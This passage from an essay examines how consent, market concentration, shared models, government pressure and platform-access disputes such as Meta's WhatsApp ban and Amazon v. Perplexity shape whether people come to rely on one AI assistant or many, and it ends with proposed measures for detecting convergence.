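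On this view, somebody could explain to Joanne how she came to lose interest in the school board and ask whether she was content with that. But a long-standing assistant might have influenced her answer too. As a practical test, researchers could pay long-term users to handle a few tasks themselves for three months, with a friendly expert to teach them, and then let them choose whether to continue. If most happily returned to their assistants, that would be good evidence that they preferred to delegate. If many kept doing the tasks themselves, their earlier contentment would look more like a response to believing the alternative was out of reach.

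### What one person's consent does to everyone else

So far the only person at risk has been the user. Suppose instead that a town has 100 residents, and each one who signs up for an assistant gains 10 units of benefit but harms every other resident by 0.2 units. The harm might come from giving one operator more influence over the town's elections, or from helping it guess things about people who never signed up.

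| Residents who join | Result for each person who joins | Result for each person who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −0.2 |
| 51 | 0 | −10.2 |
| 99 | −9.6 | −19.8 |
| 100 | −9.8 | nobody left |

A resident gains 10 by joining, whatever the others do, so even the last holdout would be worse off refusing. But if all 100 join, each also loses 0.2 for each of the 99 neighbours who join, or 19.8 in total, and ends up 9.8 worse off than if nobody had joined. No one has made a mistake, and the result would be the same if every resident had perfect information and could leave at any time.

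Consent can't justify this result because Joanne can release the operator only from duties it owes to her, not from those it owes to her neighbour. Her agreement covers the 10 units she gains and any risk to herself, but not the 19.8 units that she and the operator together impose on other people, or the 19.8 she bears because of other people's choices. Mill's rule doesn't protect the arrangement either, since he limited it to conduct that affects nobody else's interests.

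Solove gives a real example of the same pattern. Many consumer contracts require customers to take disputes to private arbitration instead of suing. Each customer loses little by agreeing, because she would probably never sue. But if nearly everyone agrees, courts decide few consumer cases and the law stops developing, which also hurts people who never signed such a contract.

The figure of 0.2 is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. If each person who joined made the others worse off by less than about 0.1, everybody would be better off when everybody joined. Joining could even benefit others if assistants made voters better informed. A loss caused by someone else also doesn't always give people a complaint. When Joanne gets a job, the other applicants lose it, but she hasn't wronged them. Residents have a stronger complaint when the harm is to something they have a right to share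 in, such as a fair election.

The residents could solve the problem only by deciding together. All 100 would vote to ban joining, even though each would join if there were no ban. But a ban is a crude solution. Suppose 30 residents gain 30 units each, perhaps because they are blind or can't read official letters easily. They would each be 10.2 units better off even if everyone joined. A ban would pass by 70 votes to 30, and those who needed the assistant most would lose it.

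Voting on the terms would be better. If independent audits and limits on combining data reduced the harm to 0.05, then with everyone joining, the 70 would each gain 5.05 and the 30 would each gain 25.05. All of them would prefer that to a ban or to no rules. The vote could take place in a legislature, a local referendum or an association that bargained for users, much as a union negotiates wages for people who couldn't do so alone.

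Collective consent of this sort differs from the sum of individual consent, because a resident who votes against the terms and loses hasn't agreed to them. Any authority the decision has over her comes from her having a fair say, protection for her basic rights and a chance to reopen the question. The conditions for valid consent also apply to the group. Voters need to know what the operator does, have more than one proposal to choose from and be able to repeal the decision later. A time limit on the rules would help, since the town would have to vote again before it became too dependent on the assistant to refuse. Residents would also need a way to learn about the proposals without going through the assistant they were voting on.

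## Whether there will be one intermediary or many

The town's residents could get an outside account of the proposals from another company's assistant. This would help only if such an assistant existed, some residents used it, and its answers didn't share the first one's bias. In 2026 many companies offered assistants, and many people used more than one. It is harder to show that the answers are independent, because rival assistants may run on the same model or make the same mistakes.

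### Shares of use in 2026

At the end of May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent of the world's AI assistant users, according to Sensor Tower figures reported by the digital agency Digital Applied (2026). Google's Gemini had 27.7 per cent and Claude 10.3 per cent. ChatGPT's share had never been below half before, and in December 2024 it was 65.3 per cent.

Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage market share and adding the squares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. American guidelines from 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In December 2024, ChatGPT's share alone contributed about 4,260. The May figures give a total of a little over 3,000 if many small assistants divide the remainder, so the market had become less concentrated but was still well above the 1,800 threshold.

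These shares probably count some people twice. Digital Applied puts ChatGPT at 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini at about 662 million and Claude at about 245 million. Dividing each number by that assistant's share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, which suggests that Sensor Tower added up the users of every assistant, counting people who use two of them twice. ChatGPT's share could therefore fall without ChatGPT losing any users, if some of them started using Gemini as well.

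Using several competing services side by side is called multi-homing. Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026) found that most of its respondents did this, but all of them were enthusiasts who had used a chatbot in the past week. Research by PYMNTS (2026), a payments news and data company, suggests that heavy users try several assistants while lighter users tend to settle on one. Among people who used assistants on their phones, ChatGPT and Gemini were effectively tied, with 40 per cent having used each.

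Using two assistants also doesn't mean comparing their answers. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT’s shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* reports that ChatGPT's users are likely to visit shopping and banking sites, while Claude's users are unusually likely to visit education and employment sites. If Joanne used Claude to find a job and ChatGPT to buy a washing machine, neither operator would know about both. But to notice a vacancy that Claude had left out, she would have to run the same job search in ChatGPT.

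Most people still use search engines. EMARKETER reports a 95 per cent overlap between the users of ChatGPT and Google, unchanged since September 2025. This gives them a second source, though Google also owns Gemini and puts AI-written answers in its search results.

About half of U.S. adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 13 per cent of adults in the same survey of 5,119 said they used chatbots to get news. An operator that wanted to explain politics to most Americans would still have needed to reach many more people.

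### What pushes people towards one assistant

Developing a leading model costs about the same however many people use it. Hadshar cites an estimate of $480 million for training Grok 4, which would be 40 cents per user with 1.2 billion users and $48 per user with 10 million. In *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2026) attribute big technology companies' dominance in chatbots to the high cost of entry. They count OpenAI and Anthropic as rare newcomers, and note that the dominant companies fund both.

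The operator of a popular assistant can also improve it for everyone by seeing which answers people reject, which tasks fail and what people ask next. How much this matters is uncertain. In web search, where people have long made the same argument, Allcott and colleagues estimated that sharing Google's data on queries and clicks with Bing would do little to change either search engine's market share.

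Defaults may matter more. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* finds that 73 per cent of people who used dedicated AI services on Android phones used Gemini, compared with 49 per cent on iPhones. PYMNTS attributes the gap more to default placement than to preference. Differences between Android and iPhone buyers may explain some of it, and nearly half of the iPhone users chose Gemini anyway. But first choices may last, and PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* finds that most people first encounter conversational AI through one dominant platform.

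In September 2025 the judge in the American case against Google over search barred it from making exclusive distribution deals for Gemini, but still let it pay phone makers and browser companies to include Gemini. A rival can therefore buy a place on the same phone if it has enough money to bid.

Payment and identity checks also favour assistants that shops already recognise. Card networks could reduce this advantage by vouching for many companies' assistants, though every assistant would then depend on the networks. Visa announced in 2025 that it was working with Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity as well as OpenAI.

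Finally, Joanne may not want to explain her budget, her commute and her heart to three assistants. This leads each person towards a single assistant, though different people may choose different ones. Scale and defaults, however, could make one company the usual choice.

### What keeps several companies in the market

No company has had the best model for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. ChatGPT remained the most widely used assistant throughout, so many users evidently don't switch each time the lead changes. But the turnover means that an operator whose product deteriorated badly would soon face a rival with a model at least as good.

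Models that anyone can download are only about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap may matter to someone who wants an agent to write complicated software, but probably not to Joanne when she needs a cover letter. A new company can build an assistant on a downloadable model without paying for the original training. The largest of these models need powerful computers, however, so someone who wants to run her assistant on her own laptop has to use a smaller one that is more than four months behind.

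In 2022, Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union thought that language models resembled tanks, which George Orwell considered naturally suited to despotism because they are expensive and hard to make. By 2025, when he wrote *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, Stanley had some hope that the models would be more like muskets, which ordinary people can own. His reasons were that more companies could build language models and that smaller versions could do useful work on local machines.

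Stratechery's 2024 article *Aggregator's AI Risk* gives a different reason to expect more than one assistant. Google and Facebook could serve nearly everybody because they offered so much material that people with opposing views could each find what they wanted. A chatbot gives one answer, and no single answer to a moral or political question can please everyone, so the users it offends have a reason to go elsewhere. A company could avoid losing them by giving each user the answer they prefer, and one operator might then keep them all.

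### Why many brands may act as one

Competing assistants sometimes run on the same model. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models, including those behind Siri, would be based on Gemini. Microsoft built its Copilot assistant largely on OpenAI's models. Someone who asked Siri to check what Gemini said about a school levy might get much the same answer in different words, although Apple could change Siri's answers with further training and its own instructions.

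Even separately built models can fail together. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan imagine two firms hiring in turn from the same applicants. Each can use its own evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator. Both may reasonably choose the algorithm, but the second firm then takes the next name on the same list without adding any judgement of its own. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the firms can make worse hires overall than if each had used its own, less accurate evaluator.

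When employers share a model, a qualified applicant can also become more likely to be rejected by all of them. Suppose Joanne is qualified for jobs at five companies, and each company's recruiter has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the recruiters make their mistakes independently, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose all five use the same model, which is wrong half as often. She receives fewer wrongful rejections on average, 0.5 instead of 1, but the chance that all five reject her rises to 1 in 10.

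Later tests suggest that different language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger, more accurate models were especially alike, even when different companies had built them. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that models also gave similar answers to questions with no right answer. When researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, nearly all the replies compared it to a river or a weaver.

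Neither experiment tested political advice, where models can differ noticeably. Grok's makers, for example, have presented it as an alternative to assistants they consider too left-wing. But if Joanne asks three assistants about the levy and they agree, their agreement counts for less than three independent opinions. An auditor could measure how much less by checking how often one assistant catches another's mistake on questions with known answers.

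### How a government can make operators act alike

The bank depositors in Zhengzhou would have gained little by switching from WeChat to its rival Alipay, because local governments issued health codes through both. A state that can give every company the same order could control people through their assistants without owning one or reducing the market to a single company.

China applies such rules directly to chatbots. Since August 2023, it has required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese companies compete hard on price and quality, but their assistants commonly refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, so switching from one to another is unlikely to get a user in Beijing an answer.

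Governments can also influence models as customers. In July 2025, President Trump ordered American agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order didn't cover the model Joanne uses at home, but a company that wants government contracts may find it easier to train one model for everybody than to maintain a separate one for the government.

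Operators don't always comply with government demands. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued the government. The dispute was about military uses of Claude rather than what Claude would tell the public, but it shows the pressure a large customer can apply. It also shows an advantage of having several operators, since a government that wants them all to comply has to persuade or defeat each one.

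A government could also seek access to the records of people's conversations. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The order wasn't aimed at political opponents, but it showed that an operator can keep a promise to delete conversations only while the law allows it. Spreading conversations among ten companies makes them harder to collect, but offers limited protection if one statute covers all ten.

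### Disputes over who may reach the user

An assistant has to reach both its users and the services they want it to deal with. In both cases, it may need permission from a company that has its own assistant.

On 15 October 2025, Meta banned rival general-purpose assistants from the interface that connects businesses to WhatsApp, leaving only Meta AI. OpenAI had reported that 50 million people used ChatGPT through WhatsApp (Kirkwood, 2026, *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law*). Competition authorities in Italy and Brazil soon secured exemptions for their own countries. In March 2026, Meta let its rivals back in for a fee, but the European Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban.

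On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days. The order lasts until the Commission makes a final decision on whether Meta broke competition law (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The Commission had used this emergency power only once before under rules dating from 2003. Ordinary investigations take almost four years on average, according to a study that Kirkwood cites, and a small assistant provider could go out of business in that time.

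Meta said it would appeal, and complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other large companies use a paid product for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It had also argued that assistants could reach people through app stores, websites and devices (Telegraph India, *European Union orders Meta to open WhatsApp to OpenAI*). In its full decision, the Commission rejected the claim that access to WhatsApp was unnecessary, along with Meta's technical reasons for the ban (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). The order can run until June 2029, and the main case was still open when the Commission published the decision in October 2026.

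The complaints came from small companies, including the maker of an assistant called Poke, but the order also helps ChatGPT, which is already the largest assistant. So opening one gatekeeper's platform can strengthen another gatekeeper. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that European law makes it easier to challenge a company that withdraws access than one that never gave it. The case may therefore lead cautious platforms to keep rival assistants out from the start.

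Amazon's case against Perplexity is about whether a store can keep out a customer's AI agent. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store, and wanted the agent to identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under a federal anti-hacking law. Perplexity replied that Amazon was protecting its advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

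A district judge temporarily banned Perplexity's Comet agent in March 2026, but an appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. The hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without permission. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the appeals court that the shopper was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity and receives instructions, but Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

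That detail could matter a lot to other assistants. A dot browses from a computer in OpenAI's cloud, so a court might decide that OpenAI itself had entered the shop's system. The judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and didn't consider an operator with more control over its agent. They also left Amazon free to set terms for its customers. If those terms forbade agents, Joanne herself could be breaking them by using one.

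The appeals court left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), but the lawsuit continues. On 1 December, a judge dismissed parts of Amazon's revised complaint and allowed its claims about the agent on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

The European Union's Digital Markets Act lists virtual assistants among the services it can cover, but it imposes duties on an assistant only once the Commission has designated that assistant. In the WhatsApp case, the Commission relied on general competition law instead. Klotz and Rama, in *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants?*, think the Commission may increasingly use emergency orders under that law alongside the act.

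The act can still affect assistants through the platforms they run on. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must let rival AI services use the Android features available to Gemini. It also set out to clarify whether chatbot companies qualify for the search data Google must share. These duties address default placement and learning from use, but they apply to Google and don't require OpenAI to open ChatGPT to anyone.

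### What interoperability, local models and public assistants would change

Interoperability rules would make it easier for a small assistant to work with the services people use. Some of the technical standards already exist. Rondina and colleagues describe the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced to give AI applications a common way to connect to outside data and tools. Agent2Agent, which Google developed, lets agents from different makers describe what they can do and work together. With such standards, a new company wouldn't have to build a separate connection to each of 4,000 apps.

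But open standards don't oblige companies to accept an agent's requests. Amazon could understand a request and still refuse it, so access also needs legal backing. Rondina and colleagues point out that agents can work as equals or under a central controller, which affects who makes decisions. If ChatGPT controlled everybody's specialised agents, open standards could strengthen OpenAI's position.

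In the Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, software entrepreneur Alex Komoroske accepts that a few companies may end up running the models because of the cost. He thinks the danger comes from combining those models with a central store of people's memories. Like Fenwick and colleagues, he proposes that people keep their histories in a private space of their own, but he adds that no company should be able to see into it. This would make leaving a provider much easier. It wouldn't correct a slant in the models, and it would need strong technical protection, because a model has to read part of the history to use it.

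An assistant on Joanne's own computer would change more. Nobody could read her conversations from a distance, close her account or rewrite the assistant's instructions overnight. A government that wanted to alter everyone's advice would have to reach millions of machines instead of one company. But the model would still contain whatever its makers had trained into it. If most local assistants came from the same two or three downloadable models, they would share those models' faults. Shops could also refuse to deal with the assistant's agents. And someone would have to supply updates, which could give that supplier control over the assistants if people installed them automatically.

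A publicly run assistant could be free of advertising and open to inspection. Switzerland took a step in this direction in September 2025, when two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with published training data and methods. Others can build on Apertus, but it is not itself an everyday assistant. A public assistant built on a similar model could give people a free alternative and auditors a baseline for comparison.

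A public assistant would also make the state an operator. Stanley notes that democracies have dealt with a similar danger in broadcasting through independent control, free speech rights and protection for competitors. Komaitis cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems last longest when the people who depend on them help to make and enforce the rules. A public assistant could follow both examples by having an independent board with seats for users. It would still have little effect on the market if hardly anyone used it, and it might need the same default placement as Gemini to compete.

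### Signs of a move towards one intermediary

Each company's share of users is a weak indicator of concentration, because someone who asks for a recipe once a month counts as much as someone who delegates everything. A better measure would be each company's share of the purchases, job applications and news questions that pass through assistants. If one company's share of all three rose for several years, and kept rising while competitors had better models, that would suggest users could no longer switch to a better assistant.

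Researchers could ask people whether they had asked two assistants the same question in the past month, and whether the second answer had ever changed their minds. If using several assistants stayed common but comparing their answers became rare, people would be relying on different operators for different parts of their lives without checking any of them.

The number of intermediaries also depends on whether new companies can enter the market. Claude's users grew by 452 per cent in the year to May 2026, according to Digital Applied, so a smaller company could still gain ground quickly. Warning signs would be several years in which no newcomer managed this, or downloadable models falling from four months behind to two years behind. Researchers could also check every few months how many large shops, banks and airlines admit agents from each of ten operators. If most admitted agents from only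 one or two, the other operators' agents could talk to Joanne but not do much for her.

A shift from many intermediaries to one would be hardest to notice if every company survived but their assistants' answers converged. To check for this, researchers could ask ten assistants the same few hundred questions each day, including some about elections, taxes on AI companies and the current government. All ten should agree on some facts. But if several changed their answer to a disputed question in the same week, with no new evidence to explain it, somebody should find out whether the changes came from the same order.
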